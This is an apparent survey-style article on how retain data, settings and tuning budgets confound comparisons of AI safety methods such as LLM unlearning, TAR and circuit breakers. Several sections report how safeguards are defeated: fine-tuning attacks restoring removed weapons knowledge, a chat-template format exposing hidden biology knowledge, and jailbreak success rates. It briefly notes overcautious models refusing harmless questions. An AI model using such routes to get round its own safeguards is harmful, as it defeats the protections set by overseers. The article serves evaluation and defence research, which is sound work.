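# Auxiliary Data and Unreported Settings as Confounds in Comparisons of AI Safety Methods

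## What a comparison of safety methods holds fixed and what it leaves open

A safety intervention is a change to a trained AI model, or to its training, that aims to remove or prevent unwanted behaviour or knowledge. Developers use these interventions to make a language model forget private data, stop an image generator from drawing a particular person, or make a chatbot refuse harmful requests. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers on one family of methods alone, all published since 2021. Researchers who propose a new method usually include a table in which it beats several older ones. They usually credit the improvement to a new objective, meaning the loss function or update rule they present as their contribution.

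The methods in the table often differ in other ways. One may have been trained on better auxiliary data, or researchers may have tried forty settings for it and only one for each of the others. The table then shows which combination of method, data and tuning scored highest, but not which of the three was responsible for the score.

### Behind one row of a results table

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical table comparing eight methods for making a language model forget facts about some of the 200 invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. One method, SimNPO, scores 0.32 for forgetting, 0.63 for privacy, 1.00 for preserved usefulness and 0.53 for the three combined. Reproducing those scores would require much more information than the method's name.

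| Behind the score | What it covers | In the SimNPO row |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The loss function or update rule | SimNPO's loss on the text to forget |
| Auxiliary data | Data or text a method needs besides the examples of what the model should lose or resist | Questions and answers about the other authors |
| Configuration | All settings outside the objective: learning rate, loss weights, training length, stopping rule, random seed, prompt template | One particular combination of these |
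| Search budget | The number of configurations researchers try for a method before they report its best result | 27 trials, the same for every method |
| Selection score | The measure that picks which trained model of each method goes into the table | Forgetting and usefulness, without privacy |

Even the objective can differ between papers that use the same name for it. Dorna and colleagues point out that NPO, an older method in the same table, has one formulation in the TOFU benchmark and another in the MUSE benchmark, so two papers can both list "NPO" but use different losses.

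The random seed and the evaluation prompt can both change a score, though researchers seldom think of them as settings. The seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. In experiments on one family of text generators, *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) found that the best result of a search was, more often than not, due to a lucky seed, so the experimenters retrained each search's best model seven times and reported the average. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which a simple paraphrase of the test questions raised an "unlearned" model's score tenfold, so how thorough a method appears can depend on the wording of the test.

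Papers leave out some of these choices. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, examined the released code of image-retrieval methods and found that the developers of one 2019 method had frozen part of the network during training without reporting it in their paper. According to a comment in the code, this improved results by 2 points on a standard dataset of bird photographs.

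### Three families of methods

Unlearning aims at a model that behaves as though it had never seen certain training data. Retraining from scratch without those data would achieve this exactly, but for a large language model it costs too much, so researchers edit the finished model. They need a forget set, the examples whose content should go, and usually a retain set, the examples that keep the model's other abilities intact during training. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write the common form of the loss as

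$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f\mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a prompt, D_f for the forget set and D_r for the retain set. The first term trains the model to give y_f, the answer its developers want after unlearning, which may be "I don't know". The second trains it to keep giving the usual answers y on the retain set, and λ is the weight on this second term. Some methods have no replacement answer and only lower the probability of the old one. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) covers these too by giving the forget term its own loss, and adds that current methods vary both this loss and λ. A change of objective therefore often comes with a change of setting.

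The retain set is defined just as loosely. Qiu and colleagues define it as all the training data outside the forget set, while *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also allows for one that developers curate separately. Two teams can therefore use the same formula but train on quite different text. Training length also matters. When Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to unlearn part of TOFU, the training loss moved steadily in one direction while the balance of forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse, so they could not have used the loss to decide when to stop.

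In preference training, people or another model compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these judgements and then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Dozens of variants exist, and Li (2026) observes in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* that each variant's paper reports results on its own base models, datasets and tests. Besides the objective, two such papers may differ in who wrote the answers, who judged them and which reward model scored them.

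Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. Liu and colleagues describe it as a game with two players: an attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail, and a defender updates the weights so that those inputs do less harm. For an image classifier f the usual form is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

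where δ is a change to the image x and Δ contains only changes too small to alter what a person sees. For a language model the attack may be a jailbreak, a prompt that someone has written to get round a safeguard. For an unlearned model it may be a short bout of further training that brings the lost content back. The strength of the attack and the moment at which training stops both belong to the configuration. Any extra examples that developers add to the original training set are auxiliary data.

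### Confounds, and a yardstick for them

A confound is a difference between the compared methods, other than the objective, that could itself produce the difference in results. Suppose two teams remove knowledge of virology from the same model. Team A uses an old loss and a retain set of general encyclopedia articles, while Team B uses a new loss and a retain set of biology textbooks without the virology chapters. Both methods remove virology equally well, but Team B's model then answers 58% of general biology questions correctly and Team A's answers 50%. Team B credits its loss, but the textbooks could also have produced the gap, since they cover the subject being tested. Running each loss with each retain set would separate the two effects, but the teams published results for only two of the four combinations.

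In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) list the failure to identify where gains come from as one of four bad habits in the field. They suspect that reviewers encourage it by favoring technical novelty. Musgrave and colleagues recommend the obvious remedy of keeping as many other things constant as possible.

It is less obvious what "constant" should mean, because methods can need different settings. Most benchmarks for unlearning in models that handle both images and text run every method with the same settings, according to *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026). In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) give an example of differing needs from optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. Lion, a newer optimizer, did best with a weight decay (a pull of the weights towards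 zero) of about 0.6, while AdamW, the standard one, did best at about 0.1, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage.

An equal search budget is a better candidate, but it also favours some methods, because a method with two settings to tune benefits more from 100 trials than a method with six. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) accepted this bias in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, arguing that practitioners face it too.

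Full reruns are expensive, so a rough check on published numbers is useful. The headline gap is the score difference between a new method and its best rival that a paper reports as its main result. The within-method spread is the range of scores one method gets when only its auxiliary data or configuration changes. If the spread is at least as wide as the gap, differences in auxiliary data or configuration could explain the gap.

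Even when a difference in settings is large enough to account for a method's whole reported gain, part of the gain may be real, as the optimizer study shows. Developers of new optimizers had claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues took the AdamW recipe that several of those developers had used as their baseline for a 100-million-parameter model and tuned only the learning rate, which made AdamW up to twice as fast. That was enough to account for the whole claimed gain. But when Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers thoroughly, the best new ones were still up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models and about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. The second experiment was needed to establish that weak tuning of the baseline explained most of the claimed speedup but not all of it.

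The spread also depends on how widely the experimenter varies the settings. A learning rate high enough to ruin the model adds a very low score that widens the range without helping the comparison. The top of the range matters more, because it shows whether the older method can match the newer method's score under settings a competent user might choose. Even if it can, the newer method has its own spread, and its reported score may not come from its best setting. A narrow spread is in some ways more informative. If no sensible choice of data or settings changes the older method's score by more than one point, those choices for the older method cannot explain a ten-point gap.

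### Audits outside AI safety

Researchers in other parts of machine learning encountered this problem first. Lipton and Steinhardt report that Melis and colleagues retuned several language models whose developers had credited their gains to new architectures. With equal tuning, the plain LSTM, a design hardly modified since 1997, performed best.

The best-known case concerns generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. By 2017 there were many competing losses for training them. Lucic and colleagues compared seven on four image datasets, using essentially the same architecture. For each loss and dataset, they tried 100 random configurations, then retrained the best one 50 times with different seeds. They concluded that most variants reach similar scores given enough search, and that none consistently beat the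 "non-saturating" loss from the original GAN paper.

The study's own results allow a milder reading. On its measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the Wasserstein GAN had a better average than the original GAN on all four datasets. The margin was a negligible 0.1 on handwritten digits, but on celebrity faces the Wasserstein GAN scored 41.3 and the original 55.0. A second Wasserstein variant scored 30.0 on faces but 20.3 on digits, where the original scored 6.8. The firmer finding is that, over a good part of the range of search budgets, a worse loss with many trials beat a better loss with few.

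Musgrave and colleagues repeated the exercise for metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Many papers had reported improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006. When each of 14 methods was given 50 rounds of automated tuning and ten final training runs, the upward trend nearly vanished. On bird photographs, the contrastive loss had the highest top-match accuracy in the main comparison, at 68.1%. On car photographs, a 2018 loss beat it by 85.5% to 81.8%, so there was some progress. The large reported gaps seem to have come partly from a 2016 implementation that made poor use of each training batch. Later authors kept citing its low scores for the old losses instead of rerunning them.

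LoRA reduces the compute needed to fine-tune a language model by training small added matrices instead of the full weights. Researchers have proposed many variants meant to improve on it. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on these variants and found that 46 still presented results under a fixed learning rate. Only one varied learning rate, batch size and matrix size together. When Lee and colleagues tuned plain LoRA and nine variants on models of up to 13 billion parameters, the methods' best scores were within 1–2% of one another.

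*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) tested plain LoRA and its variants at eight learning rates, and the results suggest that the earlier gains arose from the choice of learning rate. At the lowest rate, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1 on school mathematics problems, while plain LoRA scored 52.8. Across all eight rates, however, plain LoRA's best score was higher than those of most variants.

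In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) estimates how common weak baselines are in machine learning on networks such as molecules and citation links. Ritzert used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one score was significantly worse than a score recorded elsewhere for the same method. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the extraction can merge results from incompatible test protocols and the analysis does not correct for the number of comparisons. The problem was less frequent on the Open Graph Benchmark, whose maintainers keep a public leaderboard where researchers can look up the best known score for a baseline.

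## Retain data in language-model unlearning

Researchers differ widely in how they choose data for the retain loss, the term that protects a model's other abilities. In some papers, this choice affects a method's retention score more than the new objective does.

### Two retain losses

One common retain loss is the ordinary training loss, which raises the likelihood of the answers written in the retain set. Papers often label it GD, for gradient descent. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, use both. Written out, they are

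$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\Big[\sum_{y} p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

where p_θ gives the probabilities of the model in training and p_θ₀ those of the frozen original.

If the original model gives the right answer to a retain question a probability of 0.3, the likelihood loss on that question starts at −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. This loss falls as the probability approaches 1, so it trains the model to give the right answer a higher probability than it originally did. The KL loss starts at zero and grows if the probability moves in either direction. It has no effect on the first training step and acts only after the forget loss has changed the model.

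*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a large difference between two unlearning methods with different retain losses. Both were used to make a three-billion-parameter Llama model forget the Challenger disaster. The original model correctly answered 27.7% of the retain questions used in training and 36.0% of fresh questions on similar topics. NPO, which lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, was paired with a likelihood loss on the retain data. It raised the first score to 76.5% but lowered the second to 20.8%. JensUn, which uses a relative of the KL loss to keep output probabilities near the original model's, left the scores almost unchanged at 26.9% and 36.0%. The two methods also have different forget losses, so the retain loss may not explain the whole difference.

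Neither loss constrains the model on text outside the retain set, so its behaviour there depends on how far the training generalises. The retain set in this experiment covered related events but not the shuttle itself. Before unlearning, the model answered 44% of questions about the shuttle that were unrelated to the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. After unlearning with four of the six methods, it could answer none. Five of the six also lowered its score on questions that only share a word or phrase with the forgotten topic, such as one about the depth of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific.

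### What researchers retain

Retain data can be close to the target in several senses. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget J. K. Rowling, an example from *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (Chang and Lee, 2025). The developer could retain general text unrelated to her. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset. On a benchmark such as TOFU, the easiest choice is the remaining questions, which cover the invented authors the model should still know.

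Neighbour data is more closely related to the forget target. If the target is Rowling, neighbours may be other writers, such as Mark Twain, or people with a direct link to her, such as the actress Emma Watson. *Opt-Out* (2024) presents ELUDe, a large dataset of this kind drawn from Wikipedia. Chang and Lee add questions of the same form as those in the forget set. For example, if the forget set includes "When was Rowling born?", the retain set includes "When was Nelson Mandela born?" SUITE, the training and test set that Peleg and colleagues built, mixes several kinds of retain data.

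Retain sets vary in size as much as in content. *CURaTE* (2026) lists retain sets of 150 to 3,800 examples for four benchmarks, and cites the effort of collecting them as a reason to prefer methods that need none.

| Kind of retain data | Where it appears | Size |
|---|---|---|
| General text | WikiText, in Ling and colleagues | 500 examples |
| Remaining benchmark items | TOFU, in *CURaTE* | 3,800 questions |
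| Direct neighbours | ELUDe, in *Opt-Out* | 90,954 samples on 144 entities |
| Topics at graded distances | SUITE, in Peleg and colleagues | 250–275 questions per target |
| Questions of the same form | SUITE | 75 questions per target |
| Questions sharing words with the target | SUITE | 50 questions per target |
| General-knowledge questions | SUITE | 50 questions per target |

The ratio of retain to forget data also differs. TOFU has 3,800 retain questions and 200 forget questions, a ratio of 19 to 1. ELUDe has about six retain samples for every forget sample, while Peleg and colleagues repeat their forget questions until the two sets are the same size.

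### Experiments that change the retain data

Chang and Lee ran the most direct test. They made an eight-billion-parameter Llama model forget ten famous people, using three retain sets in turn: people in the same profession as the targets, people directly linked to them, and questions of the same form. They tested each resulting model on all three kinds of data, and repeated this for four forget losses and both retain losses. To keep the comparison fair, they adjusted the training settings until every run reached a similar level of forgetting.

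To get questions of the same form as the forget questions, Chang and Lee had GPT-4o mask the names and dates in the forget questions, grouped the masked questions that differed by only a few edits, and filled the resulting templates with new people and things. Unlearning damaged the model's answers to these questions most. One plausible reason is that a model trained not to answer "When was X born?" for ten people partly learns not to answer it for anyone. The extra damage persisted when Chang and Lee reworded the test questions, so it does not depend on exact wording.

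The model kept the most of its original score on same-form questions when the retain set also consisted of same-form questions. It kept 14.7 percentage points more than with the other retain sets under the likelihood loss, and 7.35 points more under the KL loss. On the other two kinds of question, the same-form set often matched or beat the retain sets made for them. These figures are averages over the four forget losses. Chang and Lee propose no new objective, so their study reports no gain from a new method to compare with these figures. A new method would need to lead by more than about 15 points on a test of this kind for a reader to rule out the retain set as the reason.

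Li and colleagues made a smaller change, but their paper does propose a new system, MAGE, which builds a forget set from what the model has memorized. MAGE queries the model repeatedly about a person, links the names that recur into a graph, and turns the links into questions to forget. It turns paths through the graph that avoid the person into neighbour questions to retain. When the person to forget is Taylor Swift, the answer to one of these neighbour questions is "Ed Sheeran".

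The other forget sets came with Wikipedia text as retain data, so Li and colleagues also ran MAGE with it. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones. Replacing Wikipedia text with neighbour questions raised the score on neighbours from 0.564 to 0.584 with the likelihood loss, and from 0.603 to 0.616 with the KL loss.

These gains are small, but they are larger than MAGE's lead in neighbour score. With the likelihood loss, MAGE's score is 0.003 above that of the ELUDe forget set, its closest rival on forgetting, but it would have been 0.016 below with the same Wikipedia text as ELUDe. The retain data explains none of MAGE's lead in forgetting. The model's score on the target people, where lower is better, was 0.504 with ELUDe, 0.486 with MAGE, and 0.483 with MAGE and Wikipedia text. All these figures average over only eight people, so differences of one or two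 hundredths may not be stable.

In RA², retain data also helps determine how the model represents hazardous text after unlearning. A language model turns each piece of text into a series of internal states, one per layer. RMU, an older unlearning method, pushes the states for hazardous text in a random direction. RA² instead pulls them towards anchors, which are states that the model produced on retain text. The aim is for harmless questions near the hazardous topic to still produce states that later layers can use.

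To test this, Ling and colleagues placed a hazardous biology question before an ordinary question from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and scored only the ordinary one. The original model, Zephyr-7B, got 55.9% right. After unlearning, RA² scored 42.2% and RMU 29.5%, averaged over ten seeds, although the two methods were level on MMLU without the added questions. The headline gap is 12.7 points, and both methods used WikiText as retain data.

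Shrinking the anchor set from 5,000 to 512 lowered the RA² score on this test from 41.8% to 37.0% but barely changed forgetting or plain MMLU. The drop is much larger than the variation between seeds, though RA² would still lead RMU by more than seven points. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, RA² led the best rival by only 3.7 points, less than the 4.8 points it lost on Zephyr with the smaller anchor set.

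Cutting the retain set from 500 examples to 25, with the same number of presentations, had a less obvious effect. Plain MMLU accuracy varied between 52.9% and 56.6% with no steady decline, and was 56.0% with 25 examples. Accuracy after a hazardous question rose from 41.8% to 51.8%. These results don't establish that less retain data is better, because Ling and colleagues give no forgetting scores for these runs, and a model that has forgotten less also does well on the test with a hazardous question. When they ran RA² at two-thirds of its usual strength, the model scored 53.9% on that test but still answered about half of the hazardous questions correctly.

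A competing method, NPO, narrows the gap more than either change. In a separate experiment, Ling and colleagues ran NPO with a configuration selected for that method. It scored 45.3% after a hazardous question, three points above RA², at a similar level of forgetting. RA² still scored higher on plain MMLU, by 56.6% to 54.2%, and on two other tests near the forgotten topic. Elsewhere in the paper, a version of NPO with a KL retain loss produced almost no forgetting. RA² is also sensitive to its configuration. Lowering the weight on its retain loss reduced its score to 29.3%, RMU's level.

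Peleg and colleagues changed the forget questions and the retain questions together, so their experiment cannot isolate the effect of the retain data. But they did train every method on both versions. Moving from a set modelled on an earlier benchmark to SUITE raised JensUn's retention score from 45.7% to 49.1% and that of their new method, JensUn++, from 47.1% to 50.5%. Both methods gained 3.4 points from the new data, and JensUn++ led by 1.4 points on each dataset. If they had trained JensUn on the old data and JensUn++ on the new, JensUn++ would have appeared to lead by 4.8 points. GradDiff, a simple method that reverses training on the forget set and adds a likelihood loss on the retain set, gained 21.4 points from the new data.

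| Change to the data | Score | Within-method spread | Headline gap on that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: Wikipedia text or neighbour questions | Overlap on neighbours | 0.564–0.584 | 0.003 over ELUDe |
| Ling and colleagues: 512 or 5,000 anchors | MMLU after a hazardous question | 37.0–41.8% | 12.7 points over RMU |
| Ling and colleagues: 25 to 500 retain examples | MMLU after a hazardous question | 41.8–52.0% | 12.7 points over RMU |
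| Peleg and colleagues: older data or SUITE, for JensUn | Accuracy on retain questions | 45.7–49.1% | 1.4 points over JensUn |

In two of the three papers, results vary more across retain sets than between methods. Peleg and colleagues held the data fixed when they compared methods, so their 1.4-point difference can still reflect the objective. The MAGE comparison did not hold the data fixed, so its lead of 0.003 may reflect the data instead.

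### Retain data that resembles the test

Retain data can also inflate a method's retention score if it resembles the questions used to measure retention, because the model has then been trained on similar questions. Peleg and colleagues' results for the older data show that this can distort a ranking. NPO ranked first of six methods and JensUn++ last on the retain questions used in training, but NPO ranked fifth and JensUn++ third on new questions about similar topics.

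Some widely used benchmarks allow this. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out that TOFU tests models on the training questions themselves and on altered versions of them. They also describe a more extreme case, ECO, which trains a classifier to recognise forget questions and then garbles them before they reach the model. For WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, ECO trained its classifier on the benchmark's questions rather than on the text WMDP supplies for unlearning. The testing software put a line naming the subject before each question, and the word "college" appeared only in the names of subjects that the model should retain. The classifier had learned that cue, and without the line its accuracy was 37%, worse than guessing.

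### Retain data far from the forget set

The opposite problem arises when everything in the retain set and the retention test is far from the target. A method can then damage much of the knowledge related to the target without lowering its retention score. Thaker and colleagues examined 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% scored forgetting and retention on two separate sets of questions. On TOFU, the two sets are so distinct that a program that does no unlearning nearly solves the benchmark. The program refuses if the question or the answer contains the name of a forgotten author. It refused at least 99.7% of forget questions and answered every retain question correctly.

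Thaker and colleagues then asked about a forgotten author and a retained author in one prompt. A model that had never seen the forgotten author invented an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. A model unlearned with a version of DPO, which trains it to prefer refusals, tended to refuse both. Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the forget set, had a lower retention score to begin with but lost little of it in the paired prompts.

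One test for WMDP replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2" and left the right answer where it was. Accuracy fell by 12% for the original Zephyr model and by 27% for the model unlearned with RMU. On college biology, the drops were 2% and 20%. Ling and colleagues found much less damage with a similar substitution. Their RMU version of the same model scored 56.5% on plain MMLU and 52.6% on the altered questions. RMU's fragility seems to depend on the training setup or on details of the test.

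These experiments changed the test but not the training data. They show that the usual retention scores overstate how much a model retains, but they don't show that closer retain data would repair the damage. Closer data can also interfere with forgetting, because the boundary between what to forget and what to keep is often unclear. WMDP counts college virology among the subjects a model should keep, but RMU reduces accuracy on it to about chance, and it is hard to say how much of the subject a developer should protect. In the MAGE experiment, the neighbour questions that raised the neighbour scores also made forgetting slightly worse, by 0.003 with the likelihood loss and 0.005 with the KL loss.

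BLUR, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, evaluates unlearning when forget and retain data overlap. One of its tests combines a forget question and a retain question in a single prompt. Ling and colleagues used this test to compare eight methods, scoring each answer by its overlap with the original model's answer to the retain question alone. The original model scores only 0.238 on combined prompts because adding the forget question changes its answer.

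RA² and RMU scored almost the same on retain questions alone (0.570 and 0.563) but differed more on combined prompts (0.167 and 0.129). GradDiff fell from 0.330 to 0.021, moving from fourth place to last. Adding a KL retain loss to NPO raised its score on retain questions alone from 0.188 to 0.196 but lowered its score on combined prompts from 0.057 to 0.032. Testing only separate questions would therefore have made the retain loss look like a small improvement.

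## Retain data in two safeguards: TAR and circuit breakers

Developers also use retain sets in safeguards that must withstand a determined attacker. For two of these safeguards, TAR and circuit breakers, researchers have published results for the same method with different data. These results help show how much of a safeguard's performance depends on its data.

### How TAR works

Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, and a little fine-tuning is often enough to restore knowledge that the developers removed. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) to prevent this. In their main experiments, they removed knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

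TAR has two stages. The first is ordinary unlearning by a method similar to RMU, with a likelihood loss on the retain set.

In the second stage, the developers simulate attacks. They fine-tune a copy of the model for a few dozen steps, as an attacker might, and measure how uncertain the copy's predictions on hazardous text are. They then adjust the original model so that a copy attacked in the same way would be more uncertain. The loss for this stage is

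$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{r}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\Big[-\log p_\theta(x)+\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_1}(x)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and L_TR falls as the attacked model becomes more uncertain about hazardous text. The second term is the retain loss. It keeps retain text likely and keeps the internal states h_θ close to those of θ₁, the model at the end of the first stage.

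Both stages are necessary. With the first stage alone, the model answered 61.6% of hazardous biology questions correctly after fine-tuning attacks, compared with 35.2% for the full method and 25% for random guessing. With the second stage alone, the model answered 35.5% correctly after attacks, but it still answered 47.3% correctly before any attack.

The biology retain set came from two sources. The first was a collection of 49,984 biology passages that a language model had sorted by whether they concerned cellular biology, with 7,558 going into the forget set and 42,426 into the retain set. The second was Magpie-Align, a dataset of synthetic conversations for teaching models to follow instructions.

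### Two releases with different retain data

After the first release, Tamirisa and colleagues found that Magpie-Align contained a significant amount of the content they were trying to remove, so TAR had been erasing and preserving some of the same knowledge. They cleaned the dataset and trained new models with the same method and settings, which makes comparing the two releases close to a controlled experiment on the retain set.

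Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested both in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. In its official format, the WMDP benchmark presents a question and four options as plain text, and the testing software takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. The first release scored about 25% on hazardous biology in this format, which is what random guessing would score. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions in Llama 3's chat template, the formatting that marks the user's and the model's turns in a conversation. The model now answered in free text, and GPT-4o or a human reader identified the option it had chosen. Accuracy rose above 45%. The undefended model scores about 70% in the official format, so the first release had kept a good part of the knowledge it appeared to have lost.

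The second release showed no such rise. Since Magpie-Align consists of conversations, the contamination may have trained the first model to retain biology knowledge specifically in conversational format, which the plain-text test would not have detected.

However, cleaning the retain set made the model worse at answering harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 of these questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and measured the perplexity of the answers. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text, and a high value usually means the text is garbled. The perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first release and 16.4 for the second, which often answered with nonsense.

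| Measure | Undefended | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on harmless biology (lower is better) | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |
| MMLU (%) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| HumanEval, programming (%) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered (%) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

Cleaning the data lowered the MMLU score by only 0.7 points. The damage was concentrated in ordinary biology, the subject closest to what TAR was removing, so a reader who saw only the MMLU score would underestimate it. Thaker and colleagues found the same weakness in retention tests for unlearning.

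Programming scores rose in the second release, and the model complied with fewer harmful requests. It is unclear why removing biology text would have these effects. Each release is a single trained model, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the chat-template result, because contamination would directly explain the leak.

### How much of TAR's lead depends on the data

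The contamination does not seem to have produced TAR's lead over other methods. In the original results, hazardous-biology accuracy after attacks averaged 31.3% for TAR and 57.2% for its best rival. In the revised paper, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) reported 35.2% and 61.3%, so the gap remained about 26 points.

This comparison is imperfect because the two versions used different collections of attacks. The rivals' scores before any attack are also identical in both versions, which suggests that Tamirisa and colleagues retrained only TAR. Any rival that had used the contaminated set would still be affected by it.

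A single loss weight, λ_TR, had a larger effect on general ability than the cleaning did. Raising it from 1 to 4 lowered accuracy on hazardous questions after attacks from 39.9% to 35.2%, but also lowered accuracy on the unrelated parts of MMLU from 62.5% to 54.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues used the higher weight in their final model. Much of TAR's loss of general knowledge therefore comes from a choice about how to weigh durability against usefulness. Even at the lower weight, TAR would have led its best rival by more than 21 points after attacks.

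Qi and colleagues also repeated the paper's durability tests with other random seeds and found that protection was sometimes much weaker than reported. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced it to a software bug that made their tests repeat the random orders used in training. After fixing the bug, they found that protection was consistent for 500 steps of fine-tuning but variable at 1,000.

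The 2024 TAR abstract said that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", but the 2025 version says "hundreds". Later work supports the smaller number. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred.

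### Circuit breakers and their two datasets

Circuit breakers instead defend against jailbreaks. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models so that starting to produce harmful content disrupts their internal states. The output usually turns into nonsense before it becomes useful.

The training data consist of a harmful set, which contains the content that should trigger the breaker, and a retain set. Each has its own part of the loss:

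$$\mathcal{L}=c_s\,\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\theta_0}(x_s),\,h_\theta(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\lVert h_{\theta_0}(x_r)-h_\theta(x_r)\rVert_2$$

Here x_s is an example from the harmful set, x_r is one from the retain set, and h_θ₀ and h_θ are the internal states of the original and the new model. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the first part of the loss turns the new states for harmful text away from the old ones. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so this part has no further effect once the states are at right angles. The second part keeps the new states for retain text close to the old ones.

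The weights on the two parts change during training. Zou and colleagues set c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T, where t is the current step and T is a constant that controls how fast they change. At the start, all the weight is on the harmful set. When t reaches T, the two parts have equal weight.

On Llama 3, the method cut the average success rate of harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten tests, nine of which used an attack. The model's score on MT-Bench, where another model grades its conversation out of 10, fell only from 8.05 to 8.00.

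Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write the harmful requests and answers. For the retain set they used UltraChat, a large collection of ordinary conversations, and XSTest, a set of harmless questions that overcautious models tend to refuse. Llama 3 needed two additions because it already refuses most harmful requests:

- The harmful set had to include text that gets past refusal. Otherwise a harmful request may only produce the internal states of a refusal, and the breaker never learns to recognise the harmful ones. Zou and colleagues found it practical to keep some harmful answers and delete the requests that led to them.
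- The retain set had to include refusals, so that the model would go on declining harmful requests in the normal way.

They then trained versions without each addition and compared them over six tests.

| Version for Llama 3 | Average attack success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Final version | 2.5% | 8.0 |
| Without text that gets past refusal | 5.8% | 8.1 |
| Without refusals in the retain set | 0.6% | Below 8.0 |
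| Final data, with a random-vector loss | 9.7% | 8.0 |

Adding the text that gets past refusal more than halved the attack success rate, with almost no change in conversation quality. Dropping the refusals cut attack success by three quarters but made the model less capable. A plausible reason is that refusals and harmful exchanges cover similar subjects, so preserving the refusals limits how strongly training can disrupt similar text.

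The choice of loss also mattered. With the final data, 9.7% of attacks succeeded against a loss that pulled harmful states towards random vectors, 7.2 points more than against the cosine loss. Changing only the data within one method shifted the success rate by up to 5.2 points. The losses ranked differently on a Mistral model, where 2.8% of attacks succeeded against the RMU loss, which had failed to converge on Llama 3, and 7.0% against the cosine loss. However, the cosine loss had the better MT-Bench score, 7.5 compared with 7.1.

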